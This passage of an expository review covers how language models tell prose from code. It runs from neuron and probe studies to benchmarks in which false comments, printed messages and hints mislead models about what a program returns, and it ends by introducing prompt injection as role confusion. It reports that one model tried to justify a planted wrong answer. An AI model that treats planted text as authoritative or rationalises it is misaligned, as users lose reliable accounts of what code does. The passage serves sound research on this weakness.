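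They suspect that this limit comes from the documents themselves. When they removed the 24% of documents whose labels seemed uncertain, F1 rose to about 90%. This supports their explanation less than it seems to, because they identified the uncertain documents by strong disagreement between a model's predictions and the human labels. Removing a model's likely errors will raise its score whether the documents are unclear or the model is wrong. But people also find the task difficult, since agreement between two annotators who labelled samples separately ranged from 78% for French to 84% for Swedish.

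Henriksson and colleagues examined hybrids by comparing training and test documents of each kind:

| F1 | Trained on one register per document | Trained on hybrids |
|---|---|---|
| Tested on documents with one register | 83% | 59% |
| Tested on hybrids | 55% | 82% |

The studies conclude that hybrids are hard to tell apart from other documents but not especially hard to classify. Some of the drop in performance follows almost directly from the number of labels. A model trained only on documents with one register will tend to predict one, so it will miss one of the breakfast post's two labels even if the one it predicts is correct.

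The table may not describe separately trained models. Henriksson and colleagues also give the share of all labels that each result covers: 60% and 12% in the top row, 17% and 10% in the bottom. Two models tested on the same hybrids should cover the same share. Instead, the shares differ, and all four add up to 99%, as they would if the researchers had split one model's predictions by whether it predicted one register or several. In that case, the 79% applies only where the model predicted a single register, and 77% is the figure for the whole test. The conclusion about hybrids would still hold, and would be stronger, because the model would have treated most hybrids as having one register.

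### Where the comparisons break down

Bilingual speakers use both languages in one sentence. Linguists often describe this with the matrix language frame, a theory in which one language supplies the grammar and the other supplies words. In "influencerlarımız", the noun is English and the endings are Turkish. Developers put code into English sentences in the same way, so `is_idle(400)` can be the subject of "returns".

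The reverse doesn't work, because Python's grammar allows an English sentence only when a delimiter separates it from the code. If someone deletes the `#` at the start of `accounts.py`, a human reader will still understand the first line, but Python will raise a syntax error and run none of the file.

A boundary error can do more damage in code than in text that mixes two languages. Mistaking one Spanish word for English makes one label wrong, but if a Bash script is missing a closing quotation mark, Bash treats the following lines as quoted text until it reaches another quotation mark. Token accuracy counts a mislabelled quotation mark as one error, however much text depends on it.

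Labeling each word with one language also doesn't represent nesting. POSIT could label the SQL command in `accounts.py` as code, but the label would not show that Python stores the command without running it. Bilingual writers also quote each other, but a Spanish quotation is in Spanish regardless of who reads it.

Register has a different weakness. It describes a document without dividing it up. "Recipe" and "narrative blog" are correct labels for the breakfast post, but they don't show where the recipe starts. Most of the models that Henriksson and colleagues tested also read only the first 512 tokens, so they could miss a recipe that comes after a long story. The label "contains shell commands" would be a useful warning for an agent reading a web page, but the agent would still have to find the commands.

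Registers also overlap, so a page can be partly an advertisement and partly advice, whereas a parser either accepts text or rejects it. Register is still useful for judging the author's intent. A language label for the command `rm -rf /` would be the same in a tutorial that warns against it and a maintenance script that runs it, but a register label could help to distinguish the two. Register labels can also help developers choose which text to train a model on.

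### Language models and code-switched text

A general-purpose language model can often read mixed text without special training, though usually less well than plain English. Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2026) tested this with difficult factual questions in *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* They had language models rewrite the questions as mixtures of English and another language, in 16 versions that included Spanish, Korean and Hindi in two scripts. They then compared 11 models' answers to the original and mixed questions.

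Scores fell by about 11% on average. GPT-4.1, the strongest model in the test, fell from an F1 of 40.1 to 36.8. The smaller GPT-OSS 20B lost about a quarter of its score, falling from 22.3 to 16.5. Some weak models' scores were already too low to fall much. All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

The models did slightly better on mixed questions that kept English grammar and took words from the other language. Native speakers found English words inside the other language's grammar more natural. Developers' messages usually follow the first pattern, since they put code names into English sentences. But these scores measure comprehension, and a model can answer a mixed question correctly without being able to mark where one language stops.

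*PERCEPT* (2026) tested more directly whether a model can find the switches, by having Gemini 3.5 Flash pick out the English words in Persian tweets and comments, including those spelled in Persian letters. Of the words the model picked, 95.5% were correct (precision), and it found 86.6% of the English words (recall), for an F1 of 90.8%. Human annotators compared with each other on the same task had an F1 of 86.0%. The model sometimes found nothing in tweets that were certain to contain English, and in those cases the researchers repeated the request up to three times.

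Dogan and colleagues tested two language models, GPT-4o and Qwen3-8B. Both labelled purely Turkish and purely English words reliably but made many errors on English words with Turkish endings. When the models had to recognise names of people, products and other things, their error rates were 5.2 and 6.3 times as high on these mixed words. Mixed words make up only 2.6% of the words in the benchmark but appear in two-thirds of the posts.

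## Where inside a model is the difference represented?

The words likely to follow `return` depend on the language around it. In English, "to" and "policy" are likely. In Python, `None` and `self` are common, as are `nil` and `err` in Go. A language model predicts the next token better if its hidden states encode the kind of text it is processing. Training therefore rewards the model for inferring the kind of text, even though nobody labels it.

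A model's loss on a token is −log₂ of the probability it gave that token, and training adjusts the model to lower its average loss. If `nil` followed `return` 30% of the time in Go and never in Python or English, a model that had identified the text as Go could give `nil` a probability of 30%, for a loss of 1.7 bits. A model that treated the three languages as equally likely would give it only 10%, for a loss of 3.3 bits. Identifying the language lowers the loss by varying amounts at every token where the languages diverge. The model can get some of this gain from local patterns alone, since a line such as `if err != nil` just before `return` is a strong sign of Go.

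At many positions, the mode doesn't affect the next token. Halfway through the comment in `accounts.py`, the next word will be English whether the text is a Python file or a letter, but the mode matters again at the end of the line. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) explains how training can produce information that a model doesn't need for the next token. The model uses the hidden states of earlier tokens to predict later ones, so an error at the end of the line also changes what it learns to compute in the middle. The model also uses the same weights at every position, so a computation it learned at positions where the mode matters will also run at the others.

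Rofin and colleagues trained small models on toy tasks with one or both of these effects blocked, which made this kind of information harder to recover with probes. They also examined the features of a large pretrained model, which are patterns in its hidden states that represent properties of the text. The features with unusually high or low influence on later tokens tended to concern formal domains such as code. They did not test the distinction between prose and code itself.

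### Single neurons for French and Go

In 2023, researchers found single neurons that carry some of this information. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, studied seven models from the Pythia family, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). An ordinary probe can use every neuron in a layer, so a good score shows only that the information is somewhere in that layer. They used sparse probes, which can use at most k neurons:

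score = b + w₁a₁ + … + wₖaₖ

Each a is the activity of one neuron, and training chooses the neurons, their weights w and the constant b. When k is 1, the probe is a threshold on one neuron. To find neurons that respond to a whole context, such as French text or Go code, the researchers averaged each neuron's activity over a sequence and trained the probe to predict the sequence's label. A neuron that responds only to French nouns could also predict that label, so they then recorded the best neurons' activity on every token.

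One neuron in the billion-parameter model is active on `return` in Go code but not in other programming languages. The word is the same, so the neuron must be responding to the context. However, the probes for programming languages compared source files with other source files, so they measure more directly whether a model distinguishes Go from Python than whether it distinguishes code from prose.

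Gurnee and colleagues tested whether a model uses such a neuron by fixing its activity at zero and measuring the loss again. Removing one French neuron from the 70-million-parameter model raised the loss on French text by 8% and barely affected other text. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, removing one neuron raised the loss on French text by only 0.2%. The larger model has about 44 times as many neurons, and the effect was 40 times smaller, which is consistent with larger models spreading the same information over more neurons.

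They give words in capital letters as an example of how this could happen. A small model might have one neuron for all such words, while a larger one might have separate neurons for abbreviations, Python constants and people shouting on the internet. The larger model would then be using its estimate of the mode to interpret the capitals.

Many of the code neurons are inactive inside code comments. In `accounts.py`, such a neuron would be inactive on the first line, an English comment, and active on `def is_idle(days):`. This is closer to the prose/code judgment than the probe's own task, because the probe had only one label for each file. But the paper mentions this only briefly and doesn't report how many neurons behave this way or how precisely their activity changes at the boundary between comment and code.

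Most neurons don't have such a clear role. A model needs to represent more features than it has neurons, so many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which is called superposition. Gurnee and colleagues imagine a model with 100 neurons that each respond to one feature of Python code and one of romance novels. The two rarely occur together, so if the model's hidden states also showed which kind of text it was processing, that would determine which feature a neuron stood for. They suggest that recognising Python may be useful enough to have its own neuron, unlike most niche facts.

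Even a very good score can be misleading about what a neuron does. One neuron had an F1 above 0.95 at recognising the titles of scientific papers, but titles accounted for less than half of its activity. The rest came from section headings, which were too rare in the test data to affect the score. The Go neuron might also respond to something that rarely appears in a random sample.

### Eleven programming languages and English

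Later work compared programming languages with English directly. Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, studied two models from Meta's Llama family, the general-purpose Llama 3.1 8B and the coding model CodeLlama 7B. They gave the models English Wikipedia articles and GitHub files in 11 languages, and measured how often each neuron was active. They then calculated an entropy for each neuron, which is low if its activity is concentrated in a few languages:

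share(z) = activity on language z / total activity on all languages

entropy = −Σ share(z) × log share(z)

"Activity" is the fraction of tokens on which the neuron's value is above zero. Three invented neurons show how the measure works when there are only three languages:

| English | Java | C# | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6% | 6% | 0.57 |
| 6% | 60% | 60% | 0.85 |
| 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.10 |

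A neuron that responds to two programming languages but not to English can separate code from English as sharply as a neuron that responds to only one language, but its entropy is higher, so it counts as less specific. A neuron equally active on all 11 programming languages and never on English would have an entropy of log 11, or 2.40, close to the maximum of 2.48 for 12 languages. Kargaran and colleagues kept only neurons with low entropy, about 400 for each language in their main comparison. Their method can therefore find neurons specific to English or Ruby, but it would discard a neuron that responds to code in general.

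In both models, most of the selected neurons were in layers 0 to 4, with a smaller group in layers 18 to 22. Neurons exclusive to one programming language were mostly in the last layers, 29 to 31, where the model converts its hidden states into a next-token prediction. Gurnee and colleagues found their context neurons mainly in the middle layers, but they used other models and a different definition of what makes a neuron specific, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

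Kargaran and colleagues then switched off the neurons for one language at a time. In Llama 3.1, this usually raised perplexity more for that language than for the others. In CodeLlama, only the English neurons had a clearly separate effect. The researchers suspect that CodeLlama's programming languages share most of their neurons because its later training consisted largely of code.

In both models, removing the English neurons did little harm to predictions of code. But in models trained mainly on English, researchers have found it hard to remove English neurons without also harming performance in other natural languages. English prose may therefore be easier to separate from Python than from French, at least at the level of neurons.

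Java and C# were among the hardest languages to separate. Removing the neurons selected for either language did not affect that language much more than it affected others. To see why, Kargaran and colleagues took 581 pieces of code, each written in seven programming languages, and checked whether the hidden states for two versions of the same piece were more alike than those for different pieces. C# matched the other languages best overall, with Java and the rest of the C family close behind. A neuron that helps to predict both Java and C# can't be specific to either. C# also has an unusually large set of keywords.

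A stricter test found that the entropy measure often picks the wrong neurons. Yin, Gu and Shen (2026), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, removed neurons from Llama 3.1 8B and had it write programs. They compared the entropy measure with a score of their own, which multiplies a neuron's activity by its gradient, a measure of how much the loss would change if the activity changed slightly. A neuron counts as specific to a language if its score there is at least 1.5 times its score for any other language. The table gives the percentage of programming problems that the model solved within three attempts, after losing the neurons for the language it was writing:

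| Language | No neurons removed | Chosen by entropy | Chosen by gradient score | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 47.6 | 45.9 | 6.7 | 31.1 |
| Java | 49.4 | 51.5 | 27.4 | 51.2 |
| Python | 46.3 | 42.8 | 7.9 | 37.8 |
| Go | 34.8 | 33.9 | 4.3 | 32.9 |
| JavaScript | 40.9 | 47.1 | 23.2 | 40.2 |

The random sets were the same size as the sets chosen by gradient score. 315 neurons, about 0.02% of the total, accounted for nearly all of the model's ability to write Go. The entropy neurons had little effect, and the model wrote better Java and JavaScript without them. These findings are consistent with the perplexity results of Kargaran and colleagues, because predictions can get slightly worse without making a program fail.

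These results also show the overlap between related languages. Removing the C++ neurons lowered the Java score to 31.7%, almost as far as removing the Java neurons did. But the effect varies between models. Removing the Python neurons cut the JavaScript score from 40.9% to 9.2% in Llama 3.1, but barely changed the JavaScript score in the larger Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

Yin and colleagues also identified neurons that were important in all five languages, and removing them reduced every score to zero. These could be the neurons for code in general that the entropy measure misses. But the study didn't include English, so they could equally be neurons that the model needs for any text.

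To find which layers represent grammar, Yin and colleagues trained a probe at every layer to predict each token's role in the program's syntax tree. Accuracy was highest in the earliest layers, fell to its lowest around layer 9 of Llama 3.1, and rose again towards the output. A function's hidden states changed least in the middle layers when the researchers renamed its variables or replaced it with a version in another programming language. It therefore seems that the grammar that distinguishes code from prose is easiest to detect near the input and output, and that the middle layers represent more of what the program does.

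### Comments as a concept

Comments put prose inside code files, which makes them a useful test case. In *Inside Out*, Imani, Moshirpour and Ahmed (2025) looked for a representation of comments in three 32-billion-parameter models based on Qwen2.5: a general-purpose model, a coding model and a reasoning model. They collected Java files from popular Apache projects and made a copy of each without its comments. At each of the 64 layers, they trained a linear classifier to distinguish the two versions from the hidden state of the file's last token, the only token whose hidden state can reflect the whole file.

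Classifiers trained on about 15 pairs of files reached a median accuracy above 90% across the layers of all three models. They did best on Javadocs, the documentation blocks that describe a Java class or method, reaching 96% in the coding model with 76 pairs. Even with all the training data, accuracy was 84% for inline comments (one line) and multiline comments (several such lines in a row). With the least training data, accuracy for inline comments was 52%, barely better than guessing.

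Imani and colleagues conclude that the models represent Javadocs most strongly. But Javadocs are usually the longest comments, so removing them changes a file the most, and the classifier may partly be detecting the file's length. Replacing each comment with the same amount of code would test this. The classifier also labels each file as a whole, so a high score doesn't show that the model can locate the comments.

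The next experiment tested whether this information affects the models' work. A linear classifier calculates the probability of comments from a hidden state h as sigmoid(w·h + b), where the sigmoid function converts any number into a probability. To switch the concept off, the researchers moved h just far enough against the direction of w to lower this probability to 1%. To switch it on, they moved h the other way until the probability reached 99%. For a target probability t, the distance to move along w is:

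distance = (log(t / (1 − t)) − (w·h + b)) / |w|

They did this at every layer where the classifier was accurate enough, while the models translated, completed or revised Java code. Changes in performance ranged from −90% to +67%, but both extremes are weak evidence. The +67% comes from translating Java to Python with the Javadoc concept switched off, where the general-purpose model went from 3 correct programs out of 12 to 5.

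The −90% comes from the reasoning model's revisions of code. The main measure was BLEU, which counts how many four-token sequences an answer shares with the correct one. A second version trims irrelevant text from the answer first:

| Change to the reasoning model | BLEU before | BLEU after | Trimmed BLEU before | Trimmed BLEU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiline comments off | 70.6 | 6.9 | 72.4 | 82.2 |
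| All comments off | 72.9 | 8.3 | 77.8 | 77.9 |
| All comments on | 59.8 | 7.0 | 61.1 | 55.2 |

The trimmed scores show that the model could still revise the code, so the drop probably came from extra text around its answers. Switching the concept on also had almost the same effect on BLEU as switching it off. If the direction represented comments, one would expect opposite changes to have different effects. Any change of that size to the hidden states might have disrupted the model's answers. Moving them in random directions would have tested this, but Imani and colleagues considered it unnecessary because earlier studies had shown that guided changes work.

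The code completion results are more reliable because they use up to 281 examples. The largest changes there were a fall from 36 exact matches to 28 and a rise from 32 to 38, which suggest at most a modest effect.

Imani and colleagues also gave the models the same code with ten different instructions. In the coding model, the average probability of inline comments was 0.79 when the instruction was to summarise the code and 0.44 when the instruction was to complete it. A classifier that responded only to comments in the file would produce the same probability both times. The model may rely on comments more for some tasks, as the researchers suggest, or their classifier may also be sensitive to the wording of the prompt. Neither experiment tests whether a comment misleads a model about what the code does.

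### What a probe might be detecting instead

A probe can be perfectly accurate without detecting the property it was trained to identify. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the hidden states of Qwen3-14B to identify which of three kinds of reasoning a question required. The probes were 100% accurate at layer 32. However, the questions for each kind of reasoning came from a different dataset, and a probe trained to identify the dataset was also 100% accurate. They then removed from the hidden states whatever they could predict from the dataset, the number of answer options and the length of the response. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing.

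Accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the model did represent the kind of reasoning, because each kind came from its own source. Removing everything linked to the source therefore also removed whatever a linear probe could use to detect the kind of reasoning. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their method may remove a genuine signal, and suggest removing only the number of options and the length. Their result shows that the original 100% accuracy is poor evidence that the model represents the kind of reasoning, but it doesn't rule out such a representation.

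They also moved the hidden states from one kind of reasoning towards another, to see whether the model would then correctly answer questions it had got wrong. It answered 40% correctly, compared with an average of 32% when the states were moved in 20 random directions. Five of those random directions did at least as well, but the test used at most 15 questions.

The same problem affects studies of prose and code. Kargaran and colleagues took all of their English from Wikipedia and all of their code from GitHub, so a neuron that seems specific to English could be responding to encyclopedia articles. Several controls would help:

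| Other explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| The probe detects the source of the text | Take the prose and the code from the same files |
| It detects particular tokens, such as brackets | Use the same string in both roles, such as `who am i` in a novel and after a shell prompt |
| It detects formatting, such as a code block | Train on ordinary documents, then test on English in code blocks and code in plain paragraphs |
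| It detects length | Match the lengths of the prose and the code |
| The model doesn't use the information | Change the hidden states along the probe's direction, and compare the effect with random changes of the same size |

Existing studies use some of these controls. Imani and colleagues compared two versions of each file, which rules out the source as an explanation. Gurnee and colleagues compared the same word in different programming languages, and Yin and colleagues compared their chosen neurons with random ones. A convincing study of prose and code would need to combine these controls, as would a probe for a text's role in a conversation, such as a user's message or a tool's output.

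### Features that no one specified in advance

Probes can find only what researchers decide to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler neural network that finds patterns in a model's hidden states without labels. It converts a hidden state into a much longer list of numbers, then tries to reconstruct the original from that list. Training minimises:

reconstruction error + λ × sum of the numbers in the list

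The second term is a penalty that keeps most of the numbers at zero, and λ sets its strength. Each number that remains is a feature, and researchers usually have a language model label it by examining the texts in which it is largest.

Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, drew a random sample of 25 features from five layers of Google's Gemma 2 2B. Four of them had labels related to code:

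| Layer | Label, shortened |
|---|---|
| 5 | The `namespace` keyword |
| 12 | Comments and annotations in code documentation |
| 12 | Conditional statements about functions and parameters |
| 12 | Commands and scripting for programming or system operations |

The sample is too small to show where most code features are, but it includes separate features for comments and for commands. Grindrod warns against treating such features as the basic parts of a word's meaning. If someone printed every English word and cut the sheets into strips, they could rebuild the words from strips that many words share, but no one could learn from the strips what the words mean.

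The labels can also be wrong. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) reports an attempt to control the language and capitalisation of Gemma 2 9B's answers. A feature labelled as API-related code, meaning code that calls other software, was prominent in nearly every language and condition, and the researchers treated it as redundant. Using that feature to detect code would produce many false alarms.

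Changing a feature gives stronger evidence than reading its label. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), researchers strengthened the features for particular natural languages while a model generated text. When the model generated code, it wrote comments and quoted strings in the target language but kept the required English keywords. The researchers changed only the language features, so the model must have had other information about which parts of the program were prose. The method didn't always work, and larger changes made the output less coherent.

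*Qwen-Scope* (2026) used features to diagnose a related error, in which a Qwen3 model switched into Chinese while answering an English prompt. Researchers ranked the features by their activity during the faulty answer and found a highly active one for Chinese. The same procedure might help explain why a model wrote a shell command when it should have written a sentence, although this example concerns only natural languages.

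### Which experts process code

Many recent models use a design called a mixture of experts, which divides part of each layer into smaller networks called experts. A router sends each token to a few of them, so researchers can check whether code and prose go to different experts. Researchers disagree about whether the router responds to the subject of the text or mostly to individual tokens. If it sent every bracket to the same expert, that expert would process a lot of code without representing whether the text is code or prose.

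*RouterInterp* (2026) has a language model describe what activates each expert, using examples of the same token with and without the expert active. The instructions tell the model to describe the context, and give "`(` immediately after a function name in Python" as a better description than "`(`" alone. *MoE Routing Testbed* (2026) instead separates tokens that clearly belong to one domain from generic ones such as digits and punctuation. That suits its main purpose, comparing natural languages with different scripts, but it could discard some of the best evidence when comparing prose and code.

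Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, examined individual neurons within the experts of six models. They used text from chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code, and scored each neuron's importance in each domain:

importance = √(sum over tokens of (router weight × activity)²) × output size

The router weight is how much the layer relies on that expert for a token, and the output size is how strongly the neuron affects the result. The top 6.25% of neurons in each layer were selected for each domain. Two samples from the same domain shared 58% to 74% of their selected neurons, while samples from different domains shared 15% to 24%. Random selection would give an overlap of about 6%.

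Most of the gap remained when Zhou and colleagues compared only tokens that occurred in every domain, so it isn't just a result of code having more brackets. Routing also differed by domain. Experts with more than their share of a domain's neurons received 4 to 26 percentage points more of that domain's tokens than of other domains' tokens. But these experts also processed other kinds of text, so none was a separate "code expert".

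Task format also affected which neurons were selected. Samples with the same subject or language shared only about 35% of their selected neurons when one was a multiple-choice question and the other a text generation task, compared with 61% to 67% for samples with the same format. All of the code came from generation tasks, so comparisons between code and other subjects need to keep the format constant.

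Zhou and colleagues also tracked the neurons during the training of three model families. During pretraining, when a model learns to predict ordinary text, the ranking of neurons by importance kept changing, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.94 between successive versions. During later training, which turns the model into an assistant, the correlations were above 0.99. The neurons' roles therefore seem to develop mostly before a model learns to follow instructions.

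## Which cue wins when appearance and label disagree?

The first line of `accounts.py` reads as an order to delete accounts, but its `#` makes it a comment, so Python ignores it. Here the line's appearance (its wording and style) conflicts with its label (the delimiter or tag that sets its formal status). To test which cue a model follows, researchers can change the wording or style, keep the label fixed, and check whether the model's answer changes when it shouldn't.

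Comments suit this test because Python discards them before running a program, so they can't affect the result. A language model has no such step, so a comment can influence how it processes the tokens that follow. Training could teach a model to disregard comments when predicting what a program does, but the model's architecture doesn't guarantee this.

### A program with a false comment

Lam, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CodeCrash*, added false statements to working programs and asked models what each program would return. One of their programs looks like this, with the names changed:

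```python
def cost(bits):
    total = 0
    for i in range(1, len(bits)):
        if bits[i - 1] != bits[i]:
            total += min(i, len(bits) - i)
    return total  # The return value is 3
```

The question is what `cost('0011')` returns. Wherever a character differs from the one before it, the loop counts the characters on each side of the change and adds the smaller count to the total. In `0011` the only change is in the middle, with two characters on each side, so the function returns 2. The comment's answer of 3 is wrong but plausible, since `cost('0010')` does return 3. A model that traces the loop correctly will answer 2, and one that relies on the comment will answer 3.

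### Seventeen models and three kinds of false statement

The comment in `cost` is a false hint, which gives a plausible but wrong output value. Lam and colleagues also inserted false comments, which are general statements that contradict the code beside them. In another version of the same program, the comment above the loop reads "The loop's purpose is for clarity, not computation." They also wrote statements like this as false messages, which the program prints while it runs. A `print` line is executable code, but the text it prints doesn't affect the return value any more than a comment does.

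GPT-4o wrote the false statements. The researchers checked that the statements were wrong and ran every altered program to make sure it still worked. The programs came from two collections. CRUXEval supplied 800 short functions written by a language model, all called `f`. LiveCodeBench supplied 479 questions about 85 solutions that people had submitted to the programming site LeetCode. These solutions are more complex than the CRUXEval functions and have meaningful names.

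The 17 models were GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, two versions of Claude 3.5, three Gemini models, DeepSeek-V3, four Llama models and five from the Qwen2.5 family. On the unaltered programs, they averaged 57% when they had to answer at once and 78% when they could work through the program step by step. Lam and colleagues report these average falls, in percentage points:

| Change to the program | CRUXEval, direct answer | LiveCodeBench, direct answer | Both, direct answer | Both, step by step |
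|---|---|---|---|---|
| False comments | 12.0 | 16.0 | 13.5 | 11.0 |
| False messages | 12.3 | 15.0 | 13.3 | 14.6 |
| False hints | 7.1 | 17.8 | 11.1 | 4.6 |
| Changes to the code's structure | 13.2 | 15.5 | 14.0 | 10.7 |

The last row combines three changes that leave the code's result the same: renaming everything, rewriting conditions in a roundabout way and adding code that never runs. The study's headline figure is an average fall of 23.2% relative to each model's original score. These structural changes make up half the weight of that average, so it overstates how much of the evidence concerns misleading English.

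When the models answered directly, false comments and false messages lowered accuracy by almost the same amount. Whether the false text was in a `#` comment or a `print` statement therefore made little difference on average, although it mattered for some models. On LiveCodeBench, false hints lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 74% to 42%, while false comments lowered it by only 7 points. Gemini 2.0 Flash, by contrast, lost 34 points with false comments and 13 with false hints.

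Renaming alone lowered the models' scores by 8.2 points on LiveCodeBench but by only 2.4 on CRUXEval, where the functions had no meaningful names to begin with. The new names weren't misleading, but the models had been using the original ones as evidence of what the code did.

Some of the drop in scores may come from the extra text itself, since adding code that never runs lowered them by 6.5 points, about half as much as adding false comments. Testing true comments of the same length would show how much of the drop comes from the comments being false. False hints are better evidence that false content lowers scores, because a single short comment adds very little text but lowered the models' scores on LiveCodeBench by 18 points.

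### Mistaking a comment for code, or believing it

These scores don't measure the prose/code judgment directly. A model might fail to register that a comment has no effect on execution, or it might identify the comment correctly and still rely on its content. Imani and colleagues' classifiers could detect from hidden states whether a file had comments, but this result is consistent with either explanation.

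Lam and colleagues told three models to ignore comments and anything else that wasn't code. This barely helped when the models answered directly. DeepSeek-V3's score on LiveCodeBench programs with false comments rose from 40% to 42%, compared with 68% on the original programs. When it worked step by step, the same instruction raised its score from 70% to 82%, compared with 92% on the originals. The model could evidently identify the comments well enough to discount some of them, but only when it worked step by step.

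Working step by step helped most with false hints, reducing the average fall in score from 11.1 points to 4.6. It did not protect models from false messages, where the fall grew from 13.3 points to 14.6, although it shrank from 24% to 20% as a share of the starting score, which was higher when models worked step by step. Models that traced a program line by line often copied the printed statements into their working and then reasoned from them.

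Lam and colleagues also tested three reasoning models, which training has taught to work through a problem at length before answering. All three scored above 93% on the original programs. On LiveCodeBench, their scores fell by the following numbers of points:

| Model | False comments | False messages | False hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, low effort | 12.3 | 3.6 | 19.6 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 5.6 | 0.6 | 28.4 |
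| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.7 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 4.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 |

All of the models resisted false messages better than false comments, even though the two contain similar statements. A model that couldn't tell comments from live code would probably resist both equally well. The paper concludes that reasoning models tend to treat comments as authoritative, which fits better with models believing the comments than with models mistaking them for code.

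False hints also lengthened these models' reasoning, often doubling it. QwQ-32B usually reached the right answer anyway, but on four of the 479 questions it wrote more than 32,000 tokens without settling on an answer. In a case that Lam and colleagues describe in their slides, it correctly computed the answer as −1, then turned to a comment that gave 12, tried to justify that answer, and ended up repeating "Hmm" thousands of times.

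A comment can influence a model without lowering its score. In another task, the models had to find an input that would produce a given output, and false comments raised their scores by 2 points on average. Many inputs can be correct, and a comment describing a loop as pointless may lead a model to pick a simple input that happens to work. False hints, which gave a specific wrong input, still lowered scores by 12.6 points.

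### The same test on newer models

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TREAT*, repeated the test on 16 models with programs from two other sites, GeeksforGeeks and HackerRank. It is not an independent replication, because three of the *CodeCrash* authors also worked on it and it uses the same methods for inserting false text. Seven of the models reasoned before answering and nine answered directly. Averaging the results for each group gives these falls, as a percentage of the original score:

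| Models | False comments | False messages | False hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven reasoning models | 7.4% | 3.5% | 4.9% |
| Nine models answering directly | 22.7% | 26.6% | 21.7% |
| All 16 | 16.0% | 16.5% | 14.4% |

The paper's text gives the average fall for false comments as 20.0%, but its results for individual models average 16.0%.

GPT-5 was unaffected by false comments and false messages and lost only 0.5% to hints. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost less than 2% in every case. Both models date from 2025, so the best current models may well pass this test too, at least on short programs. But reasoning alone was not enough to prevent errors. o4-mini lost 13.6% to false comments and Qwen3-235B lost 27.6%, although both had answered more than 97% of the original questions correctly. Each lost much less to false messages, which again suggests that they gave comments special weight. Claude Sonnet 4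 showed the opposite pattern, losing 2.5% to comments and 7.1% to messages.

### When relying on a comment is reasonable

One could object that these tests are unfair. Programmers write comments to explain their code, most comments are presumably accurate, and a model that uses them will usually do better. But every inserted statement in these tests is false, so they measure only the harm of trusting comments.

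Whether trust is reasonable depends on how well the model can work out the answer by itself. Suppose a comment is right with probability c and the model's own tracing is right with probability t, and that their errors are independent. If the two disagree and exactly one is right, the odds in favour of the comment are:

odds = c × (1 − t) / ((1 − c) × t)

The odds are above 1 whenever c is greater than t, so the model should follow whichever source is right more often. GPT-4o answered 65% of the original LiveCodeBench questions correctly when it answered directly and 94% when it worked step by step. If 95% of comments were accurate (an invented figure), the odds would favour the comment by about 10 to 1 when GPT-4o answered directly and be roughly even when it worked step by step. This account fits GPT-4o's results with false hints, which lowered its score by 17 points when it answered directly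 but not at all when it worked step by step.

Other results don't fit this explanation. At high effort, o3-mini answered every original LiveCodeBench question correctly, so it didn't need hints, but adding them still lowered its score by 28 points. General false comments lowered GPT-4o's score by 7 points even when it worked step by step. A comment calling a loop decorative is also easier to check than a wrong return value, because the loop visibly changes the total.

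Comments are more useful when the code doesn't exist yet. In *Talking to Itself While Coding*, Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026) had four weaker models write programs after giving them comments that stronger models had written for the same problems. Comments from solutions that passed the tests raised the weaker models' pass rate by 17.2 points on average.

That gain depended on the comments being correct. The researchers had a language model change one step or the name of the algorithm in each set of comments, which altered about a fifth of the lines. Qwen3-8B solved 54% of these problems without the comments and 71% with them, but only 48% with the altered version. Comments written for a different problem lowered the pass rate by 20.8 points on average, compared with 17.9 points for random text of the same length. This suggests that the models followed the comments whether or not they suited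 the problem.

A comment can also supply context that the code lacks. A function with a description and no body could be the start of a finished program or a blank exercise for students. Zhang, Yu and Zhang (2026) found in *Solution or Skeleton?* that changing one word of a file path in a comment, such as "solution" to "starter", made 23 models more likely to leave the function unfinished, by a median of 16.6 percentage points. The path doesn't affect execution, but it is evidence of what the author wanted.

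The reply therefore holds when the code doesn't settle the question, as with an author's purpose, the units of a number or a function that no one has written yet. It also holds, to a lesser degree, when the code is too hard for the model to trace. It fails when the model has to report what the code does and can see and reliably trace all of it. It also fails when the comments are likely to be wrong, because they are out of date or their writer had a reason to mislead. Pan and colleagues cite earlier work that found comments by language models often inaccurate, so trusting comments may become less reasonable as models write a larger share of code.

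Comments can sway people too. *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, a 2025 paper on how programmers adopt AI-generated code, describes an earlier study by Börstler and Paech in which the presence of comments made code seem more readable to programmers, regardless of the comments' quality.

Commented-out code creates the opposite conflict. A programmer can switch off a line of Python by putting `#` in front of it, and the line then looks like code but is labeled as a comment. *Comment Traps* (2025) placed defective commented-out lines just above the point where two coding assistants, GitHub Copilot and Cursor, had to continue a program. These lines led the assistants to write code with more defects. Trust in explanations can't account for this, because the commented-out lines don't explain anything.

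### Tags and style in a conversation

Chat software also labels text, using tags to mark each part of a conversation as the developer's instructions, a user's message, the model's reasoning, the model's answer, or a tool's output. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) used probes to measure whether a model's hidden states follow these tags or the style of the text.

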